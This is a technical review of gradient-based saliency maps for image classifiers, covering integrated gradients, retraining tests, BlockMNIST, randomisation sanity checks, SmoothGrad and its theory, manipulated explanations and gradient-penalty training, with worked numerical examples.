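Suppose a logit is f = 10a + b, where a and b are two measurements of an image. Across images, a typically varies by 0.01 and b by 5. The gradient is 10 for a and 1 for b, so a gradient map shows a as ten times brighter than b. But the variation in a moves the logit by only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while the variation in b moves it by 5, so almost all the difference in score between images comes from b. Changing a is still more effective for an attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.05, because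 it moves the logit by up to 0.5, compared with 0.05 for b.

The faint input in the earlier two-input example also had a large gradient, but it predicted the class as well as the strong one did. Here a is faint and nearly irrelevant. The gradient alone can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how much an input varies.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can also be important and have a gradient of zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example, the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the whole value of F is due to x, but a small change in x doesn't change F. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. If a network already has all the evidence of fur that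 it can use, slightly more or less fur doesn't change the score, and the fur is dark in the gradient map. Using logits avoids the flat parts of the softmax but not saturation inside the network.

Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), is an attempt to measure contribution. It starts from a baseline picture x′, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture x, averaging the gradient on the way:

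attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x.

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in F. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For f = 10a + b, if the baseline is the typical values of a and b, an image with a 0.01 above its typical value and b 5 above gets attributions of 0.1 for a and 5 for b, so b now ranks first.

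The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black patches of a panda get no attribution however much the classifier relies on them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is the only one with certain desirable properties. It gives four sets of axioms, each of which only this method satisfies. These strengthen the case for the method but don't determine which baseline suits a photograph.

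### Retraining on the brightest pixels

Many users of gradient maps assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption by removing pixels and retraining. They trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by the size of the logit gradient. They then made two new versions of the data, one that kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else. Finally, they trained a new network of the same design on each version and compared the two on test images masked in the same way:

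DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful. Without retraining, a network may fail on masked images merely because it wasn't trained on any. An earlier version of the test, by Hooker and colleagues, measured only the top-ranked pixels and found plain gradients no better than a random ranking.

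DiffROAR scores varied among standard models. They were positive for simple fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, and about zero for similar networks on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were negative whenever the masks kept less than about 40% of the pixels. Robust models scored much higher, and their scores rose with the size of the perturbations used in training. On three other convolutional designs, with 20% of pixels kept, Shah and colleagues found scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for standard models and about 15 for robust ones. Ranking pixels by the gradient of the loss gave similar results.

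DiffROAR measures how well a new model can predict the class from the remaining pixels, which is closer to contribution than to sensitivity. The gradient can therefore correctly give the effect of a small change even when DiffROAR is negative. In the example of f = 10a + b, a new model can learn very little about the score from a alone but almost everything from b alone, so DiffROAR would be negative.

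Retraining a network on the remaining pixels doesn't quite measure how much they contributed to the original network's decision either, because the new network may use them differently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation, and also that the test is useless when every feature carries the same information. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant, so a scattered fifth of the pixels could preserve a picture better than a compact fifth located where the evidence is. The pattern of blank pixels may also reveal the object's outline. These are reasons to want an experiment in which the researchers know where the evidence is.

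### A bright block with no information

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST for this purpose. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged.

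The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where useful features occur in other images. To test this, they put the digit on top in every image. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit.

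A simplified example shows why. Suppose an image has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five values classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are zero in any particular image. For a slightly more general version of this data, with blocks of values in place of single values, Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a similar solution, which separates the classes by the largest possible margin. Its loss gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in the blocks that never do. In practice, a standard network 10,000 units wide also gave equal weight to all five positions.

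A robust network can't simply add up the five values. If an attacker may change each value by 0.35, the changes add up to 1.75, more than enough to overturn a signal of 1. The network can resist this attack by ignoring values smaller than 0.35 in size. The gradient is then zero at the empty positions, but the signal still affects the score because the attacker can reduce it only to 0.65. In the experiment, the gradient of a network trained against changes of this size did pick out the one position with the signal.

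The standard network's gradient again measures sensitivity correctly, since digit strokes in the uninformative block would affect the score. Shah and colleagues say this seems natural in hindsight, but that a user could easily conclude that the square pattern had influenced the prediction. On BlockMNIST, methods meant to improve on the gradient also highlighted the uninformative block for standard networks. These included integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and even occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output.

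### Randomising weights and labels

A saliency map can also fail by showing features of the picture regardless of what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in two ways. The first test replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and checked whether the maps changed. The second trained networks on smaller data sets with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a method gives much the same map in both cases, the map can't be explaining how the network relates images to classes.

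Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps however many layers were random, and so did its combination with GradCAM. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially.

The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the correlation between rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

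Adebayo and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the worst-looking maps passed. When the model's weights are random, its gradient is white noise, unrelated to the original map. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies those weights by the pixel values, so the picture's outlines remain visible, as in the maps that Bordt and colleagues showed to people. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

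Passing is weak evidence that a map is informative. One of the similarity measures in the tests, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps in a small region, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated patches of noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so the maps count as very different. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that pure noise gets among the best possible scores, and that this helps explain why plain gradients do so well.

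They also argue that a good map should sometimes stay similar when part of the network is randomised. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, because skip connections carry much of the signal past the random layer. And if the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it. These arguments justify some similarity when part of a network is random, but not maps that hardly change when all of it is.

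Guided Backpropagation may still reveal something about the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation's maps, like those of the plain gradient, highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test that replaced patches of an image with a blurred copy, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. Randomization tests and occlusion tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders.

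### Whether the metrics agree

The deletion test from *RISE* can give contradictory results depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on the replacement used.

Even for a linear model, the saliency method that scores highest depends on how the test changes the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best ranking uses that product, and integrated gradients scores highest. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by the weight times the noise, so the best ranking uses the weight alone, and the plain gradient scores highest. The first test measures how much each pixel contributes to the score and the second measures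 how sensitive the score is to each pixel, although researchers describe both as measures of faithfulness.

The insertion test ranked methods more consistently, but about 80% of its score came from images very unlike natural ones. Picard and colleagues suggest that the test favours whichever method makes the picture look normal again soonest. This is another reason to discount FORGrad's gains on that test.

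Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images throughout. For ResNet-50, the plain gradient and integrated gradients scored as follows:

| Measure | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.006 | 0.005 | higher |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.138 | 0.035 | higher |
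| Brightest pixel within a box around the object (0.61 for a random pixel) | 0.82 | 0.92 | higher |
| Max sensitivity | 0.770 | 0.887 | lower |

Both faithfulness measures compare attributions with the effect of altering pixels. Across all methods and networks, the average faithfulness correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by more than 0.2. The methods did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 random sets of pixels per image, so the measure might do better with more sets. The faithfulness estimate differed somewhat more between methods, but a method's score depended on the network. GradCAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a vision transformer.

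Other recent comparisons come from medicine and document analysis, so they are less direct evidence about photographs. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a classifier of breast scans. When they deleted patches by painting them black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead removed the patches from the transformer's computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The same two methods led in every version, but their advantage over a random ranking nearly disappeared when patches were painted black. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, which may limit how far the result applies.

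*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) applied 20 metrics to 13 methods and found that a method's rank varied widely between metrics. Integrated gradients was among the few methods that ranked high for both faithfulness and plausibility to people.

On models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found strong correlations among five faithfulness measures, but none between those five and either infidelity or monotonicity. The soft pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues made their largest gain on infidelity, so that gain may not carry over to other tests. Even when metrics agree, the map they favor may not be good, since *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) constructed naive maps that scored well on two common metrics.

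Better metrics may reduce the disagreement but probably won't end it. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. A high score is useful only to someone who knows how the test changes the picture and whether they care about that change.

### What the three explanations predict

The randomisation tests can't distinguish between real patterns, noise and off-manifold freedom as explanations, because under all three the gradient depends on the weights and should change when they are randomised.

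DiffROAR is more informative. If large gradients mostly marked real but invisible patterns, a network retrained on the pixels with the largest gradients should do at least as well as one retrained on those with the smallest. The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are evidence against this, but they are not conclusive, because a fine texture extends over many neighbouring pixels, and blanking out most of them may destroy it while leaving coarse shapes recognisable.

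If the gradient were mostly noise, its ranking would be close to random and DiffROAR close to zero. This matches the results for pictures of clothing and for two of the three additional designs, but not the ResNets' consistently negative scores. Robust networks of the same design had high scores, so pooling and strides alone do not make a gradient uninformative.

Off-manifold freedom can account for negative scores, because a pixel that hardly varies between images may have a large gradient but reveal little about the class, like a in f = 10a + b when a is nearly constant. Shah and colleagues did not check whether the pixels with the largest gradients were the ones that varied least. They found that gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training and at least ten times larger. Random values left over from the start of training are therefore not the main source of the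 gradient, although their networks used weight decay, which would tend to remove such values.

BlockMNIST separates the explanations best. Noise from the network's design can't be why the uninformative block was bright, because the same designs left it dark when the digit was always on top. The block was bright because the networks had learned to respond to digit strokes in either position. Off-manifold freedom explains why training did not remove this unneeded sensitivity. No training image had digits in both blocks, so responding to strokes in the wrong one did not hurt the networks' performance in training. Shah and colleagues also see their results as support for the idea that robust training brings a classifier closer to the data manifold. But BlockMNIST images are far simpler than photographs, and although feature leakage explains why a map is bright in the wrong place, it doesn't explain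 why the map is grainy.

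## Whether smoothing a gradient reveals the model or replaces it

A common remedy for a grainy gradient map is to average the grain away. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a simple way to do this:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every pixel value of the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit at the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the gradients.

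For n copies,

SmoothGrad(x) = (∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)) / n,

where each ε is a fresh sample of noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps of an Inception v3 network by eye. They preferred a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still used 10% noise and 50 copies. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, 10–20% is 25 to 51 levels, so the copies are visibly speckled.

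The method rests on a conjecture that much of the grain comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a picture into an identical-looking copy with noise of only 0.01. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot. The team argued that averaging the derivatives over nearby pictures is more meaningful than taking their value at one point, because nothing in ordinary training makes them vary smoothly.

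The SmoothGrad paper's evidence that the maps improved was visual. In a sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on uniform backgrounds. The paper could not explain the effect of the background, and acknowledged that the added noise might simply affect some textures more than others. Looking at the maps also can't show whether the grain that smoothing removed was part of how the network classifies.

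### The gradient of a blurred model

It is possible to say exactly what SmoothGrad computes. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. This blurs the model across neighbouring pictures, which is different from blurring a picture across neighbouring pixels. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε).

With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the plain gradient map of f_σ. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this result and describes f_σ as a different model. The map explains f_σ exactly, but explains the original classifier only to the extent that the two behave alike.

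The result holds only for signed gradients. As Sarpong and Commey point out, a program that averages absolute values does not compute the gradient of any smoothed model. Smilkov and colleagues recommended showing absolute values for ImageNet pictures, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. The result still holds if the program averages the signed gradients before taking the absolute value.

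Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad also has a second description. Suppose someone records the logit for a huge number of noisy copies and fits a linear model to the results by least squares. The weight of each pixel in that model is

(covariance between the pixel's value and the logit) / σ²,

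and this equals its SmoothGrad value. No other set of weights predicts the logit better across the noisy copies. A plain gradient has the same advantage only for infinitesimal changes.

### Two kinds of roughness

A function of one variable shows what the averaging does:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This function never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spreads the copies over several waves of the ripple, so the cosine averages out to almost exactly zero and the average gradient is about 1. Averaging the gradient's absolute values instead would give about 6.4.

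At x = 0, the gradient is 11 and the smoothed gradient is 1. Each is the better guide at its own scale:

| Step from x = 0 | Actual change in f | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The example also shows why the number of copies matters. The individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 still has a typical error of 1, as large as the right answer. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for SmoothGrad in general, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the largest gradient, but only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. In their experiments, which included data from online shopping and finance, far fewer copies were enough. Still, some of the grain in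 a SmoothGrad map may be sampling error.

An early paper disputed that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average as a Taylor series. They found the plain gradient plus terms in higher derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing. But the higher terms can do the smoothing themselves. For the ripple at x = 0, the series is

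1 + 10 × (1 − 50 + 1,250 − …),

and the bracket adds up to e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. The higher terms cancel the ripple in the plain gradient.

A linear model with a checkerboard of positive and negative weights has the same gradient for every picture, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a picture changes nothing, however much noise is added. Averaging each value in the map with its neighbours would wipe the map out, because the positive and negative values would cancel.

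The opposite holds for a model whose score changes sharply with average brightness. Only averaging its gradients over lighter and darker pictures would help. SmoothGrad therefore removes gradient variation across inputs, while a spatial filter such as FORGrad removes fine detail. Grain that fades under SmoothGrad must have varied between the noisy copies of the picture. Grain that remains after averaging over many copies is a stable part of how the model responds near that picture.

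### Curvature and manipulated maps

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a gradient map can change greatly when the picture barely changes. They searched for a faint perturbation to a photograph of a dog that would turn its saliency map into that of a cat while keeping the network's output the same. In another example, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They repeated the search for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on VGG16. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. The method also worked on three other networks.

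Anders and colleagues later produced arbitrary maps by altering the network, but here only the picture changes. The manipulated map is the correct gradient at the manipulated picture, so the problem is that the gradient at one picture is a poor guide to the gradient at a nearly identical one.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by curvature. All pictures with the same score form a surface in the space of pictures, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. If a tiny move along the surface turns the gradient round, the surface must bend sharply. ReLU networks have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. A softplus unit rounds off the kink:

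softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β.

A large β makes it almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β makes it gentler. For a softplus network, they proved that

change in the direction of the gradient ≤ β × C × distance along the surface,

where C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β tightens this limit on what an attacker can do to the map.

They therefore proposed replacing the ReLUs with softplus units only when computing the explanation, and found that a β of around 1 works well. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated pictures returned to roughly what they had been before the attack. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. Both kinds of map were also much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. For a network with a single ReLU unit, they proved that softening the unit is equivalent to SmoothGrad with nearly Gaussian noise. For deep networks,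 they only observed that the two kinds of map look similar. Softening needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Wang and colleagues proved that, in networks of any depth, the SmoothGrad gradients at two pictures differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the pictures, where F is the maximum absolute value of the score and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. They then attacked the saliency maps of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet50, allowing changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. SmoothGrad withstood the attacks better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on most measures.

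A map can resist manipulation without being faithful, as a blank map would. Softening also changes the forward pass. With β at 1, a unit whose input is zero returns 0.69 instead of zero, and such differences can build up over many layers. The soft pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid this by softening only the backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that as β fell, the gradient maps looked more like Guided Backpropagation maps. Those maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, which is a reason to run the same check on softened maps before trusting them.

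### Stability across training sets

A map can also be unstable because it depends on which images the network happened to learn from. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how SmoothGrad affects this. They define stability error by how much a map is expected to change when one training image is replaced, and fidelity error as the expected distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient. They proved upper limits on both:

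stability error of SmoothGrad ≤ (limit for the plain gradient) × (K/σ)ᵃ,

fidelity error of SmoothGrad ≤ Λ × σ × √m.

Here K and Λ depend on the network, a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the training procedure, and m is the number of inputs. More noise lowers the first limit and raises the second.

The limits describe worst cases, so they don't prove that the actual errors change in this way. The first limit is also less reassuring than it looks, because two maps can agree simply by both being close to zero. The proof assumes that the network rescales large inputs, which keeps its scores bounded. Averaging a bounded score over very wide noise makes it nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero whatever the training images were.

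The experiments are better evidence. Ye and Farnia split ImageNet's training images into two sets of 500,000, trained a ResNet50 on each, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test pictures. They also compared published networks with different training recipes or designs. For each smoothed map, they used 100 copies of the picture with 15% noise. The table gives the overlap between the two maps' 500 brightest pixels, calculated as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

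| Networks compared | Overlap, plain gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training images | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most cases. The overlap depends only on which pixels are brightest, so shrinking the gradients can't by itself raise it. Structural similarity between the maps rose less, from 0.163 to 0.227 for different training images, and stayed at 0.201 for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

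The two maps still agree poorly. An overlap of 0.122 means they share roughly 109 of their 500 brightest pixels, compared with about 57 before smoothing and 5 by chance. This fits the finding of Woerl and colleagues that even SmoothGrad maps from different training runs differ more than they agree.

Fidelity error rose steadily with σ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fidelity here means closeness to the original gradient, which is narrower than faithfulness to the model. In the ripple example, the smoothed gradient of 1 is far from the original 11, yet it predicts the effect of all but the smallest steps much better. The higher fidelity error reflects lost information about very small changes, and whether that matters depends on which changes the user cares about.

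### From sharp transitions to grain

The two worked examples show that gradient variation and fine detail can occur separately. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the two tend to occur together in networks trained on photographs, because sharp changes in the network's output cause fine detail in its gradient.

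To measure fine detail, they split a map into spatial frequencies and compute its expected frequency:

expected frequency = sum of (frequency × share of the map's power at that frequency).

Grainy maps have higher values than smooth ones. Before the calculation, each pixel's value is replaced with its rank so that a few very bright pixels don't dominate.

Their main theorem is that two spectra fall off at proportional rates at high frequencies, provided that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. One spectrum describes how abruptly the network's output changes as pixel values change, and the other describes how abruptly the gradient changes from one pixel to the next.

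The proof treats the network as a function that scores a picture by its similarity to training images. Suppose the similarity at each position is exp(−|d|), where d is the picture's pixel value minus the training image's. This function has a sharp peak at d = 0, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1. Wherever the picture goes from darker than the training image to brighter between neighbouring pixels, d crosses zero and the gradient jumps. Such a jump contains high spatial frequencies. If the peak were rounded, the slope would pass gradually through zero and the gradient would be smooth there.

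This mechanism is plausible, but the proof simplifies a great deal by using a theory of extremely wide networks, a single training image and an approximation around one crossing point. The proof also assumes that what the network has learned varies as gradually across the picture as photographs do, so it does not cover the linear checkerboard model, which has a grainy gradient without any sharp transitions.

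Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the prediction by training convolutional networks of three to five layers with softplus units from the start. They used pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Across ten training runs per data set, expected frequency rose consistently with β, so sharper units gave grainier gradients. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, generally increased the gradients' fine detail a lot, while skip connections increased it slightly.

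In the main comparison, training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy, 60% on Imagenette, so that all the networks performed about equally well. Without this cap, the effect on fine detail was less clear, and the more strongly softened networks ended up less accurate. The sharp transitions evidently contributed something useful for classification.

Training on noisy pictures had a negligible effect on fine detail in these experiments. Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps visibly cleaner and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the best results. The findings may be compatible, since one concerns a map's spectrum and the other its appearance, but the disagreement leaves it uncertain whether such training reliably makes maps cleaner.

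### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat many explanation methods as gradients of a smoother surrogate model. SmoothGrad constructs this surrogate explicitly, while in other methods it is implicit. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the surrogate's gradient and the original's, summed over the data. The surrogate is usually inaccessible, so they estimate the gap from the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The softened network has a β of 0.9.

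| | Small ReLU network | Small softened network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap for integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap for Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Gap for GradCAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

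The softened network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, which had an expected frequency of 0.286. The plain gradient's gap is zero by definition because it uses no surrogate. Changing the network can therefore give a smooth map that is also an exact gradient, but the changed network may classify less well. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes later work in which Dombrowski and colleagues also trained softplus networks from scratch, as a defence against manipulated maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead smooths a network's internal feature maps during adversarial training.

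SmoothGrad reduced expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network but by only about 6% in ResNet50 and hardly at all in the vision transformer. This suggests that in the larger networks much of the fine detail is stable across noisy copies, like the checkerboard in the linear model. It also fits Muzellec and colleagues' finding that filtering a SmoothGrad map still changed its scores considerably.

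The estimated gap is a crude measure of faithfulness because it compares only the average frequency of two maps. A large gap suggests that a method has altered the gradient, but a small gap is weak evidence that it hasn't. For example, a gradient map flipped left to right would have a gap of zero but highlight the wrong side of the picture. Integrated gradients has one of the smallest gaps in the table, even though it measures contribution rather than sensitivity, which is what the gradient measures. Guided Backpropagation has a gap of zero in two networks, probably because it changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, and these networks have none.

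ReLUs are also not the only cause of grain. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette and found an expected frequency of 0.239 for the one with ReLUs and 0.248 for the one with GELUs, a smooth alternative. Their theory predicts the opposite, and they suggest that transformers may not fit its assumptions. Smooth activations are now the norm in new designs, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). Satkiewicz and colleagues found that the gradient of a vision transformer without ReLUs changed as much under slight noise as that of a ResNet50, so newer networks may need smoothing as much as older ones.

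### Which map suits which use

On one reading of these results, smoothing recovers the behaviour that matters, which is how the network responds to visible changes. A person who asks why a network answered "panda" is thinking of changes such as a missing ear, and a derivative that reverses after an invisible change is a poor guide to those. The least-squares result of Agarwal and colleagues supports this reading by showing that SmoothGrad best predicts the response to noise that people can see.

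Random noise is an unusual kind of visible change, however, because it spreads over all 150,528 directions at once. With a σ of 0.15, it typically moves a picture by only 0.15 in any one chosen direction, whereas a sign step of one brightness level moves the picture by 1.5 in a single direction. Covering an ear also moves the picture a long way in one direction. SmoothGrad is optimal for random noise, but experiments have to show whether it also predicts the effect of covering an ear. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues, it raised ResNet50's faithfulness score only slightly, and in tests by Shah and colleagues, it still highlighted the uninformative block in BlockMNIST.

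On the opposing reading, smoothing hides a sensitivity the model really has. An attacker can exploit steep, small-scale changes in the score that the smoothed gradient doesn't show. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the loss gradient indicates how often small attacks succeed. Averaging gradients that point in different directions produces a smaller gradient than a typical one, so a smoothed map can make a fragile classifier look safer than it is.

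It is less clear whether smoothing hides the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. If the network responds linearly to a faint pattern, the pattern survives any amount of averaging. It may also survive if it covers the whole picture. A pattern with an amplitude of 0.01 at every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 3.9, while the noise typically moves the picture by only 0.15 in that direction. But a convolutional network begins with small filters, and within a patch of three by three pixels in three colours, the same pattern has a length of only 0.05. The noise can mask it there before later layers combine the evidence. SmoothGrad probably preserves some invisible patterns and erases others.

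The plain gradient suits anyone who needs to know how this particular network responds to very small changes, for example to judge how easy it is to attack. Ye and Farnia also recommend staying close to the original gradient when debugging a misclassification. Smoothed maps and averages over several networks suit scientists who use a classifier to learn about the world. Smoothed maps are also safer when someone may have tampered with the picture to alter its map. Each noise level σ defines a different blurred model, so a smoothed map should come with its σ. Comparing maps at several noise levels shows which features depend on that choice.

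## Whether penalising gradients in training makes saliency maps easier to interpret

Smoothing changes the map and leaves the classifier alone. Developers can instead train the classifier so that its plain input gradient stays small. The most direct way is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss:

penalised loss = L(x) + λ‖∇L(x)‖².

Here L(x) is the ordinary loss on a training picture x, ∇L(x) is its input gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

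To reduce this loss, the training program has to differentiate twice. A first backward pass from the loss to the pixels gives ∇L, and the program sums the squares of its entries. A second backward pass runs through that whole calculation, including the first backward pass, to find how changing each weight would change this sum. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this method in 1992 as "double backpropagation".

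The penalty applies to the loss gradient, whereas most saliency maps show the logit gradient. A network can therefore lower the penalty on a picture by assigning its label a probability closer to 1, which shrinks only the loss gradient. For pictures where that probability stays well below 1, the penalty still pushes the weights towards smaller values.

Gradient penalties are closely related to adversarial training. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Adding that product to the original loss approximates the loss on the perturbed picture without building it.

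### An early test on digits and letters

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran an early test of the penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in many typefaces. The penalised networks were generally the most resistant to large perturbations made for other networks, though adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better against perturbations no larger than those in their training. But perturbations made for the penalised networks fooled every network, including the penalised ones. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only slightly, partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez considered only penalty strengths that kept at least 97% of it.

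Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a study with 11 people, who saw digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, and named the two digits they found most plausible. For handwritten digits, the participants found the network's mistake reasonable in 41.8% of cases with the penalised network and 26.0% with the standard one. For house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. With so few people, neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The participants did not rate any saliency maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps by eye and found those of the penalised networks smoother and more intuitive, but said they could make no quantitative claims about them.

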